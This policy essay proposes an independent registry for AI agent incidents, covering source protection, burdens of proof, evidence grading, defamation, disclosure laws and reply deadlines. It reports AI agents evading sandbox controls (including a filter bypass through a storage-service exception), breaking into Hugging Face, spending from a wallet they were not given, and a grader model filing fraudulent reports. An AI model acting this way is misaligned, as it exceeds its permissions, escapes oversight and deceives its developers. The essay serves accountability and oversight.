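A registry that promised an employee confidentiality could share the employee's name with only one or two staff and let the employee read any letter before it goes out. But it could not promise that the employer wouldn't work out who had talked. If only five engineers knew about an incident, one precise detail might identify the source, and the company may have a record of who opened a document.

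The registry's keeper could not promise to refuse if a judge ordered it to hand over its files, and laws that protect journalists' sources might not apply to a registry. The keeper should explain this before it asks an employee for a name, and delete identifying details it no longer needs. It should not use money from AI developers to pay for the employee's lawyer.

Often the safest way for a registry to use an employee is to have them point to evidence that outsiders can obtain. Someone inside OpenAI could have told a registry in July to look at old German wikis, without copying any internal documents. The registry's keeper could then have found the messages in the public edit history and built the case on them. The employee might still have broken a confidentiality agreement, but the registry would not need to reveal that anyone had spoken. This would not work for a failure that left no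 trace outside the company.

If a company retaliates against an employee, the registry could send a letter like the Working Group's prompt intervention letters against reprisals. The letter would ask the developer to stop, and the registry could publish it if the employee agreed. The registry would be appealing to the party responsible for the retaliation, as the Working Group often does when it asks a state to protect people whom that state is threatening.

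A witness to a disappearance may face violence, while an AI company's employee is more likely to lose a salary, shares or a career. Being known abroad may give the witness some safety, but a letter of protest could help the company identify an employee who is still anonymous. The registry should send such a letter only if the employer already knows who the person is and the person consents.

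## Proving a case when the developer holds the records

A website owner can save the site's own logs, but the developer usually holds the records that would show whose agent was responsible. These include transcripts of the agent's actions, its instructions, and the company's network logs. Even investigators invited by the developer depend on it for these records. In its report on the Hugging Face breach, METR (2026) thanks OpenAI for supplying a more comprehensive set of transcripts in mid-August, after the investigators had noted that their data was incomplete. A registry would probably not have received even the incomplete set.

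Human rights courts have faced a similar problem with disappearances. The leading case concerns a student in Honduras.

### Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras

On the afternoon of 12 September 1981, heavily armed men in civilian clothes seized Manfredo Velásquez in a car park in central Tegucigalpa. They drove a white Ford without number plates. He never reappeared. The Inter-American Commission took his case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which gave its judgment on 29 July 1988.

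The Court first had to decide who must prove the facts (the burden of proof) and how convincing the evidence must be (the standard of proof). It left the burden with the Commission in principle, because the Commission was making the accusation. It set no fixed standard, but held that such a serious charge against a state needed evidence capable of establishing the truth "in a convincing manner".

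The Commission had no official record of the arrest, so its case depended largely on inference:

1. Honduran officials carried out or tolerated a practice of disappearances, and the practice was designed to conceal and destroy evidence.
2. The state controlled the means of checking what happened on its territory, so outsiders could not be expected to produce direct proof.
3. What happened to Velásquez matched the practice.
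4. The government offered little to rebut the accusation.

The Court accepted that the state would be responsible if the Commission proved these points. It found that 100 to 150 people had disappeared between 1981 and 1984. The kidnappers often worked in daylight and drove cars with tinted glass, which required a special permit. Officials denied holding people who later turned up in their custody. Velásquez's case fitted the pattern because the authorities considered his activities dangerous, armed men took him in the same manner, and officials also denied holding him.

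Witnesses also testified about Velásquez himself, though much of this testimony was second-hand. A former prisoner said he had heard a man in the next room give his name as Manfredo Velásquez and ask for help. A former soldier repeated a lieutenant's account of the killing. The government attacked the witnesses over their motives and criminal records, but it had no concrete evidence that they had lied, which the Court required.

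The judgment also allows a court to treat "the silence of the accused or elusive or ambiguous answers" as an acknowledgement if nothing else in the record contradicts it. The Court noted that this would not apply in a criminal trial. It has kept its rule on circumstantial evidence in later cases, including one in the database of CEJIL, a human rights law organisation.

### Which premises hold for a company

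A developer controls the evidence at least as tightly as Honduras did, because nobody outside a company can watch a training run the way passers-by can see armed men in a car park. A developer should therefore not be able to defeat a report merely by pointing out that the source has no internal logs.

The premise about concealment is much weaker for AI developers. The Court relied on inference partly because the Honduran practice was meant to destroy evidence, whereas a company may delete logs to save money or protect its customers' privacy. But if a developer deletes relevant records after the registry has asked it in writing to keep them, the registry can reasonably hold the loss against the developer. GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data developers must preserve. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted by Nolan, compared the outside review of the Hugging Face breach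 to a plane crash investigation in which the wreckage had already been destroyed.

A pattern of similar acts also proves less about a company than it did about Honduras, where the kidnappers' weapons and permits pointed to the security forces. Several developers' agents have broken into outside systems, so an unexplained break-in could have come from any of them. Relying on the pattern would also disadvantage companies that disclose incidents. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents, which gives it a long record of known incidents, while a company that had notified nobody would appear to have no pattern.

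Honduras had promised in the American Convention on Human Rights to ensure the rights of everyone under its jurisdiction, and the Court held that this promise included a duty to investigate. A developer has no comparable duty to everyone whose website its agents visit. The EU requires reports of serious incidents, but GovAI points out that it does not require an independent external investigation. A company that ignores a registry's letter may be behaving badly without breaking any law.

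A registry should accept circumstantial evidence but should not treat silence as an admission. The Inter-American Court could summon witnesses, and to be fair to Honduras it admitted late evidence and ordered more. A registry has no such powers, and a developer may not have replied because the registry's letter went to the wrong department.

The Working Group gives no verdict, so it avoids these questions and needs only a documented, plausible report to send a letter. A registry can use the same low threshold for its private letters, but it needs a higher one before it publishes a company's name, because the entry could harm a company that had nothing to do with the incident.

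### What each kind of evidence can show

Network addresses show where traffic came from. On DseWiki, the German site that agents used as a message board, about 98.5 percent of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. OpenAI often uses Azure, but so do many other companies, and anyone with a credit card can rent a server there. An address that belongs to the developer is much better evidence, although an employee or a customer might be using it.

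Server logs record when a visitor came and what it requested, but the amount of detail depends on the type of request. Willison explains that DseWiki's old software accepted edits sent as GET requests, which browsers normally use to fetch a page. A server usually logs the full URL of a GET request, and on DseWiki that URL could contain the text of the edit. If an agent submits an ordinary form instead, the log may show only a time, a network address and a page.

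A victim with excellent logs may still be unable to identify the developer, as Hugging Face found. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. No outsider could have recognised the unreleased model from its behaviour.

The text that agents leave behind is easy to find but also to fake. The agents on DseWiki used 3,700 different names, many of which referred to OpenAI. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) calls them "self-identifying OpenAI agents", since anyone can type a company's name into a form. Details that an outsider would be unlikely to know are stronger evidence. One message described how to get around the filter on the agents' web traffic by using an exception for a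 Microsoft storage service. A prankster would have had to guess that detail, and OpenAI could have checked it against its own settings.

Account records can show who registered an account or paid for a server. The cloud provider or the developer usually holds these records, and neither is likely to give them to a registry without a court order. The records can also point to the wrong person. When agents used other people's exposed keys to query an FBI statistics site, the site's records would presumably have led to the owners of the keys.

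Testimony is often the only evidence of what a company knew, and it needs close reading, as do denials. For example, Willison calls OpenAI's denial that its legal team discouraged investigation of the wiki incident "quite narrow". The denial does not address when officials first knew. The registry should ask insiders how they know what they report, and record whether they saw it in a document or heard it from a colleague.

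News coverage mostly repeats other evidence. The Inter-American Court did not accept many press clippings as documents in their own right, but it used them where they reproduced officials' public statements or corroborated witnesses. A registry could do the same. Dozens of outlets covered the wiki incident, but most relied on the same research and the same Reuters story, so counting them as separate sources would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Some also added mistakes. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed until late August, although the site's moderator noticed on 2 June.

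### Impersonators, open models and customers

Pranksters can copy traces once they are published, so traces dated before publication are more reliable than later ones, provided the site's dates are trustworthy. A backup or an independent web archive can help confirm those dates.

Humans can also write or suggest posts that look like the work of agents. *Best Of Moltbook*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a social network for AI agents, argues that humans could not have written all the comments, because too many appeared too quickly. It warns that any particularly interesting post might still have been a human's idea. The same caution applies to a registry's evidence, because a hoaxer would be most tempted to write the most striking messages.

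Identifying the model does not necessarily identify who ran it. With an open-weight model, the developer may have no record of the event, because the agent could have been running on a stranger's computer. The registry could ask the developer for technical help, but it should not list the developer as failing to acknowledge an incident that the developer cannot check.

If a customer runs an agent through the developer's own service, the developer can probably look up the account. But the customer's instructions may explain behaviour that seems autonomous. Gizmodo describes an AI agent that wrote about being banned by Wikipedia's editors. The agent's owner said he "might have suggested" the topic. An entry should therefore list the model and the operator separately, with "unknown" for either if necessary.

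### Proposals for identifying agents

GovAI recommends requiring more reliable agent attribution. In its October statement, quoted by Greig, the Wikimedia Foundation similarly asked for AI systems that non-profit website owners "can easily identify", so that the owners can choose how these systems use their services.

Digital signatures are one way to do this. The developer would sign each of its agents' requests with a secret key, and the website would check the signature against a public key. A valid signature would be strong evidence of where the request came from, but a missing one would prove very little, because an agent that had escaped its sandbox might send requests by a route that does not sign them. Signatures would help most with agents that stay within the developer's systems, such as those on DseWiki, whose traffic apparently passed through a company filter.

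A comment in the forum thread *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills* outlines a way to make a developer's private logs more trustworthy:

1. The developer keeps a log of events to which it can add entries but from which it cannot remove any.
2. Every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything has happened, it publishes a short signed code that depends on the log's current contents. The code does not reveal the contents or even the size of the log.
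3. If someone later asks about an incident, the developer reveals the relevant entry, with a mathematical proof that the entry was in the log when it published the code.

The commenter cites ChatGPT for the idea's feasibility, but commitments of this kind are a standard tool in cryptography. They would make it hard for a developer to alter its records after receiving a letter, but they would not show that it had logged everything, and it could still refuse to reveal an entry.

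### Evidence grades

Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023) describes how the nonprofit assesses claims that explosive weapons have killed or injured civilians in Gaza. Without access to the armed forces' files, Airwars works from public sources and compares them with official statements. It labels who carried out a strike and separately grades the evidence that civilians were harmed. The table adapts those grades to the registry.

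| Airwars grade | Airwars' test | Possible registry grade |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A belligerent has accepted responsibility | Acknowledged, and so not on the list |
| Fair | Two or more sources give a reasonable account that includes who was responsible | *Strong* if independent kinds of evidence point to one developer and at least one would be hard to fake; *fair* if someone could have imitated all of them |
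| Weak | Too little corroboration of the harm or of who caused it | *Weak* if only one kind of evidence points to the developer, or if all of it could easily be a copy |
| Contested | Sources disagree about responsibility, or the evidence is inconclusive | *Contested* if credible evidence also points to someone else |
| Discounted | New information suggests that the original claim was wrong | *Discounted*, with the developer's name removed |

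The public list could include cases graded strong or fair, with the developer's name and the grade beside it. A weak case should go into the file of unexplained activity without the developer's name, even if the developer never answers, because its silence does not strengthen the evidence. A contested case could stay on the public list only while the evidence still pointed mainly to one developer.

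For a grade of "fair", Airwars' general method also looks for likely or confirmed military action nearby on the date in question. The registry could similarly check whether a developer was known to be running agents on similar tasks at the time. Airwars relaxes its usual rule in Gaza. Local sources there rarely name Israeli forces because the bombardment is so intense that they take Israeli responsibility for granted, so one source that mentions a belligerent can be enough. The registry should not follow this example. If it assumed that unexplained agents were OpenAI's because most known cases are, it would soon accuse OpenAI of something another company had done.

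The grade should apply to who was responsible, and a separate label should show how certain it is that the event happened. For example, a wiki's edit history can prove that someone made 200 edits without proving who made them. Sidhu and colleagues describe an existing classification system that attaches "known" or "potential" to each label, which would be enough here.

One entry may also contain claims of different strength. Bot Mutiny quotes Wikimedia as using "believe" when identifying whose agents edited its wikis, "also likely" when identifying whose agents took notes, and "may have contributed" when discussing the cause of the outage. A registry that reduced these claims to "OpenAI's agents took down Wikipedia" would overstate both the evidence and the outage, which affected only a data query service.

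Grading takes work, and Airwars puts material through at least three rounds of review before publishing it. It can still handle many cases, and in June 2026 it released findings on 1,000 incidents across 14 countries in the 40-day Iran war. Airwars has also used freedom of information law to find out more. According to Briefly's *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm risks undermining public confidence*, a tribunal in a case Airwars brought found that the British government's secrecy about how it tracks civilian deaths risked undermining public confidence. Such laws generally do not apply to private companies, but a registry could use them to ask a public body for records of an AI agent's activity on that body's website.

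### A strong report and a weak one

On 4 September, the day before OpenAI confirmed the incident, the DseWiki evidence would have made a strong report. The edit history proved that the event had happened. The Azure addresses, the account names and a message that seemed to describe an internal network all pointed to OpenAI. Visits from OpenAI's addresses just before the activity stopped also pointed to the company, as did two people who told Reuters that its officials knew about the incident.

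Each of these facts has an innocent explanation, but together they make a hoax unlikely. A hoaxer would have had to rent Azure servers, post thousands of messages months before anyone was looking, invent a plausible account of the company's network and attract visits from its addresses. The case would have been graded strong even without the two insiders. OpenAI's confirmation the next day supports that grade, though one correct grade is little evidence that the grading system works.

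As an example of a weak report, suppose a teacher finds six posts on an old class wiki. The posts are dated 10 September, the account is called "OAIResearcher9", the traffic came from Azure, and two phrases match messages on DseWiki. A teenager who had read the news could have produced all of this evidence in an afternoon, even though it is of several kinds. OpenAI's admission, quoted by NDTV, that its agents wrote to "several internet sites" makes the report more plausible but doesn't confirm it. The evidence for most of the sites that volunteers found in the first week was similarly weak.

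The keeper should grade the teacher's report as weak and keep OpenAI's name out of the public file. A backup showing that the posts already existed in June would raise the grade. A match between the wiki's private logs and those of another affected site would also raise it, because a prankster could not have copied addresses that nobody had published.

### The cost of a mistake

A false entry can damage a company's reputation and take staff away from real incidents. Even a private letter costs the company money to investigate. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says that reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity is costing it more than $500,000 a day. A letter that gives an exact time and network address should be far cheaper to check than one asking whether the company's agents have ever visited a site. The keeper could also combine several weak reports in one letter.

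A competitor might submit a false report to embarrass a rival, and an investor who had bet against a company's shares could profit from a convincing hoax. The rule against anonymous filing helps a little, because the keeper can ask how the source obtained the evidence. If the registry accuses the wrong company, it may also stop looking for the right one.

Careless summaries can mislead readers even when there is no hoax. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, combines the wiki activity and the attack on Hugging Face into one story, although OpenAI says they were unrelated. A reader could easily conclude that the agents on the wiki had planned the attack.

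### Defamation and the right of reply

The Working Group's members have legal protection that a private registry would lack. Under a 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, experts on UN missions are immune from lawsuits over what they say or write in the course of their work, unless the UN waives that immunity. In the 1990s, two firms in Malaysia sued Param Cumaraswamy, the UN's expert on the independence of judges and lawyers, over remarks in a magazine interview. The International Court of Justice concluded in 1999 that he was immune.

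A private registry's exposure to defamation claims would depend on the country. In the United States, a prominent developer would probably count as a public figure, so it would have to prove that the registry knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In England, a company must first show serious financial loss, but the registry would then normally have to prove that the statement was true or that it had published responsibly in the public interest. Legal fees could bankrupt a small registry even if it won.

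Attributing an accusation to a source is not enough protection, because someone who repeats a defamatory claim can be liable for it too. Nor is the word "alleged", which the AI Incident Database uses in its definition of an incident. The safest entries consist of facts that the registry can prove. For example:

> Between 3 and 5 June, accounts with names referring to the developer made 40 edits to this website from a commercial cloud service. The registry asked the developer on 1 July whether its agents were responsible. The developer has not replied.

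The developer could still argue that readers would take the entry as an accusation, so it should give the evidence grade and describe any other plausible explanation, such as an impersonator. It should avoid words like "hacked" and "covered up" unless the registry has evidence of a break-in or of deliberate concealment.

The developer also needs a fair chance to respond before publication. The registry should send the developer the dates, addresses and messages it relies on, after removing anything that would identify a confidential source. The developer then cannot object, as OpenAI did over the wiki, that it has not seen the findings. The registry should print the reply, or a fair summary if it is long, beside the allegation. This gives readers the other side and helps show a court that the registry acted responsibly.

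A registry that asks for a reply must also take it seriously. If a developer sends logs showing that the traffic came from someone else and the registry publishes the accusation anyway, the correspondence could become the best evidence against the registry in court. Someone who did not build the case should examine the reply, and the registry should withdraw the developer's name if the logs hold up. If the entry is already public, the correction should appear in the same place, so that people who saw the accusation are likely to see the correction too.

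## Getting an answer from the developer

Many governments do not reply to the Working Group, even though they have two reasons to answer that a company would lack if a private registry wrote to it. Under the 1992 Declaration, a state must promptly investigate whenever there are reasonable grounds to believe that an enforced disappearance has taken place, even without a formal complaint. The Group also reports to the Human Rights Council, where states sit as elected members or observers and hear their own conduct discussed.

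A developer that ignored the registry would break no law and would not have to answer to a Council. It might still reply because officials, investors or customers wanted to know why it had not replied, or because it did not want "No reply" listed beside its name.

### What developers already have to report

No general US law requires AI companies to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). The table combines the securities rule they describe with the AI laws that Fischer and Presta compare.

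| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State authorities |
| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours, from the beginning of 2027 | State authorities |
| European Union, AI Act | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |
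| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that a listed company considers material to investors | Four business days | The public |

The rules require companies to report certain events, but not to answer outsiders' questions about them. Only the securities rule requires companies to report directly to the public.

California's law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which the public, as well as developers, can report a critical safety incident. A report must give the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. A registry could report its most serious cases through this channel and tell the developer that it had done so. The developer would then know that a state official might soon ask the same question, and that the state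 can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

The channel would be useless for most of the incidents of 2026, because SB 53 recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
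4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. The fourth category comes closest to covering it, since the agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but that category requires both deception of the developer and a greater risk of catastrophe. GovAI reports that California officials said the attack did not meet the threshold. If a break-in at a major technology company does not qualify, neither would a false murder tip or a few thousand posts on an old wiki.

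The EU's definition covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission has said that serious cybersecurity breaches also count, but that guidance is not binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office anyway, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

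Older laws do not cover most of these events either. All 50 US states require companies to notify people about certain leaks of personal data, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks did not expose any. The main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation, and when an agent acts by itself, it is hard to identify that person.

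Small incidents can also add up to something serious without any one of them crossing a threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act that found no mechanism for combining related incidents below the threshold and no duty to report near misses. OpenAI's agents misused the websites of more than 100 organisations, which would count as more than 100 trivial events under a law that treats each website separately. The registry could publish a running total for each developer alongside the individual cases.

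Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found are in binding law, and duties mostly fall on the companies that use AI models rather than those that build them. A website owner in one of these jurisdictions would therefore have little hope of getting an answer from the developer through local law.

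California's deadline also depends on what the developer has noticed, because it runs from discovery. Hoefer finds at least three different clocks in the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and a deadline like California's would have started only when Anthropic detected the tip, more than two months after the event. A company can therefore avoid missing such a deadline by not looking for incidents. The registry's letter could start the clock, since a developer that checks the dates and addresses against its own logs and finds a match has discovered the incident. For that reason, a cautious lawyer might prefer that the developer not receive the letter.

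### The White House process

The Trump administration says that reporting is mandatory, but it has not explained what happens to a company that fails to report. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded to Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026 with a statement that called notification and repair a national security obligation for all AI companies but specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

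Trump's Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle advanced AI. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The task force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but their first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

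There was still no rule a month later, when Michael described progress at a meeting on 12 November on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share information about cybersecurity. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes the standards as possible approaches that the task force had discussed but not adopted.

Companies still have practical reasons to cooperate with this process. Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have also signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". A developer that depends on foreign sales is unlikely to ignore a call from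 Michael's office. But the government seems very unlikely to restrict exports over edits to a chemistry wiki, and a report to federal officials may never reach the wiki's owner.

Voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA advises developers to create inbound channels for reports of control incidents and for information from affected third parties. This may be the most useful development of these weeks for a registry, because a developer that followed the advice would have an address for the registry's letters and could not easily say that one had been lost. The guidance also covers coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information with the public.

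### How companies disclosed incidents in 2026

OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach because it tried to finish its internal investigation first. It later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The explanation is believable, since investigators do not like to report facts that may turn out to be wrong. But even a notice that something had happened would have let the people running the portal check their own systems during that month.

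Google's conduct over Gemini is a more encouraging sign that a registry could get answers, though it reflects less well on Google. Google said nothing publicly for almost two months, then confirmed the three break-ins when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident a day after Reuters published its story. In both cases, an outsider that had specific evidence and was willing to publish it got an answer quickly.

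A new registry would probably have few readers of its own, so it would depend on journalists, regulators and researchers picking up its entries.

OpenAI has since become more systematic. In mid-September it introduced a framework for reporting misalignment, its term for models acting against their developers' intentions, and revealed six more incidents at the same time (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). By 16 October its disclosure page described 19 cases. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most were from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

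The four incidents added most recently all happened in June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it. The model questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September and published it in October. Such delays come mostly from slow detection, so a disclosure deadline does not shorten them. A letter from outside the company might shorten them, but only if someone there had noticed the incident.

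OpenAI can also publish incidents quickly. Its page listed an incident from 6 October within ten days. In that incident, a model that the company uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

In another of the four cases, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI did not name the website and did not immediately respond when *Fortune* asked which one it was. OpenAI may have had a good reason not to name it, such as a request from the agency. A health department that found a similar download in its logs would still need to ask OpenAI whether the website was its own, and the registry could ask on its behalf.

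Voluntary disclosure on this scale is very new. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a November 2025 survey of company policies, found no information on any Anthropic framework for reporting serious incidents, although the company published reports on people misusing its models. Within a year Anthropic had published several detailed accounts of its own models' misbehaviour. Companies that adopt a practice this quickly could also drop it quickly, for instance if candid reports started to lose them lawsuits.

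### Investors, customers and courts

Investors have so far learned very little about AI incidents from official filings, though they might seem natural allies of a registry because an incident can cost a company money. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database involving 21 companies listed in the United States. They searched the companies' annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

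| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A description of the specific incident | 4 |
| Only a directly related legal consequence | 3 |
| Only general language about similar risks | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

General warnings were common but vague, and only 84 of the 278 matched both the technology and the type of harm in the incident. Severity made no detectable difference, and 40 of the 42 severe incidents had no substantive disclosure. The few incidents that companies disclosed had usually affected their accounts or led to formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its robotaxi business.

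These figures do not show that anyone broke the law, because companies have to tell investors only what is material to them, and most of the incidents probably were not. The sample is also a poor match for the registry's cases, because it includes many years of self-driving car accidents and other failures that had already been in the news, and it leaves out private companies, as Anthropic was until its shares began trading in November 2026. The study suggests that companies tell investors about an incident once it has a known financial cost, but few registry entries will have one.

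*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, OReilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission should define which AI incidents are material. Its examples include major service outages, systematic model failures and errors that a company must put right for many customers. These mainly harm the company's own business. Break-ins by an AI agent to strangers' servers might count as a systematic failure if they happened often enough, but a single intrusion probably would not.

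A large customer could press the developer more directly. A bank or hospital that buys AI agents could ask about the developer's open cases, or require in the contract that the developer answer the registry's letters by the deadline. Doing so would be in the customer's own interest, because an agent that ignores its limits on someone else's network may do the same on the customer's.

Legislators have asked companies similar questions to the ones a registry would ask, with mixed results, and courts can order a company to hand over records once somebody sues. The registry's letter would matter in court because its date would show when the company was told about an incident. Merken and Scarcella explain that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. Prosecutors could argue that a company had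 recklessly or knowingly allowed an AI system's misconduct. In either kind of case, the letter would make it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know.

That gives developers a reason to read their mail, but perhaps also to reply in one carefully drafted sentence. The registry should expect many such replies at first and ask follow-up questions.

### How WHO and CERT/CC press for answers

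Two established bodies regularly question parties who would prefer to say nothing, and neither of them waits for a family to file a case.

The World Health Organization (WHO) works under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country. Governments have to notify it of certain outbreaks, but they may be slow to do so, as China was with SARS in 2002 and 2003. The version of the regulations adopted in 2005 therefore lets WHO act on unofficial information, such as a newspaper article or a message from a doctor. Articles 9 and 10 set out the procedure:

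1. WHO assesses the report and passes the information to the government of the country concerned.
2. It asks the government to verify the report, and must do this before taking any action based on it.
3. The government has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply or acknowledgement, together with whatever public health information is available.
4. If the event could become an international emergency, WHO offers to help assess it. If the government declines, WHO may share what it knows with other countries, provided that the size of the risk justifies doing so.

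WHO used this procedure at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day, and they replied on 3 January with details of 44 patients. The reply was a day or so late by the treaty's standard and did not explain how the disease was spreading, but it gave WHO official information to publish within days.

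The 24-hour rule is the part worth copying because it separates acknowledging a question from answering it. OpenAI failed to make that distinction with Australia. The registry cannot copy the treaty behind the rule, under which governments have promised to reply, although even WHO cannot fine them for being late.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University is closer to the registry's position. It receives reports of software flaws and passes them to the companies responsible, but has no power over those companies. Its policy is to publish a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the company, whether or not a fix is available. It can publish earlier or later in unusual circumstances, such as when attackers are already using the flaw or a fix requires changes to an industry standard.

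If a vendor stays silent, CERT/CC still publishes a notice, without the vendor's side of the story. The notice lists each vendor as "affected", "not affected" or "unknown", and states when a vendor has not responded. These labels are neutral, so "unknown" does not accuse a silent vendor of anything, but customers can see that other vendors answered.

Google would struggle to object to such deadlines in principle, because it imposes them on others. Its Project Zero security team normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, or seven days if attackers are already exploiting it.

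AI incidents are harder to verify than software flaws. CERT/CC can often test a flaw on its own copy of the program and confirm it before the vendor responds. A registry cannot rerun an AI incident, because the agent is no longer running, the model may never have been public, and the developer holds the instructions. Publishing a case when a deadline passes does not make the evidence stronger, so the registry should apply the deadline only to cases whose evidence of responsibility it has graded strong or fair.

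### A reply timetable

The registry could ask for a quick acknowledgement, as WHO does, and publish on a fixed date, as CERT/CC does. In this draft, the count of days starts when the developer receives the letter.

| Day | The registry | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sends its evidence to the developer's reporting channel and to a named safety or legal contact | Stops any routine deletion of the relevant records |
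| 3 | Tries another route, such as a telephone call, if nobody has confirmed receipt | Confirms receipt and names a person who will handle the case |
| 15 | Sends a reminder if it has had no preliminary answer | Says whether the agent was its own, was someone else's or is still unidentified, and whether the activity has stopped |
| 45 | Publishes the case, with any reply, unless the developer has acknowledged the incident | Acknowledges the incident in public or explains why it disputes the case |
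| 75 | Publishes the case if it granted an extension | Finishes the work for which it asked for more time |

A developer could get the 30-day extension only once, and only if it had sent a preliminary answer by day 15 and told the affected party what it knew. Without these conditions, developers would routinely reply by asking for more time. After the developer answered, the affected party or whoever found the incident would need time to examine the answer, as families have under the Working Group's six-month rule.

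If an agent still seems active, or has taken private data or interfered with a hospital or power company, the registry should ask the developer for an acknowledgement within 24 hours and publish after seven days. It should alert the affected organisation at once, without waiting for a reply.

Forty-five days is a compromise. Developers will probably complain that it is too short, although Anthropic published its report only about two weeks after detecting the false tip. Google's silence over Gemini lasted longer than 45 days, so a registry that had written to Google promptly would have published the case before the newspaper called.

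The timetable would sometimes be too slow. If the researchers who found the messages on DseWiki in late August had gone only to a registry, the deadline for a reply would have fallen in mid-October. They went to Reuters and had OpenAI's confirmation on 5 September. The registry should therefore never ask a source to keep quiet while it waits for a reply. If the story comes out first, the registry can publish early, after giving the developer a day or two to respond to its evidence.

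While it waits for a reply, the registry could publish the number of letters it has sent without naming anyone. Project Zero has experimented with announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, that it has made a report and whose product is affected. For an AI incident, naming the company this early would defeat the purpose of the private period, which is partly meant to protect a company that had nothing to do with the event.

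### Information that would help attackers

A description of how an agent broke into a system may teach people how to do it. The registry needs exceptions for such details, but they should be as narrow as possible, because developers will have an incentive to stretch them.

- *Unrepaired weaknesses.* The registry should leave out the method, and the name of the affected organisation if the name alone would attract attackers. It can publish both once the organisation has repaired the weakness, if the organisation agrees to be named.
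- *Ways around a developer's controls.* If an agent escaped through a gap in its sandbox, or a certain instruction reliably makes a model misbehave, the entry needs only to record that this happened. Readers do not need the technique in order to understand that the developer has not answered.
- *Passwords, access keys and personal data.* The registry should never publish these, even after the case is over.
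- *Criminal investigations and national security.* A delay should require a written request from a public authority, with an end date. US securities rules take this approach to cyberattacks. A company cannot postpone its report on national security grounds by its own decision. The Attorney General has to determine that disclosure would pose a substantial risk, and the first delay lasts up to 30 days.

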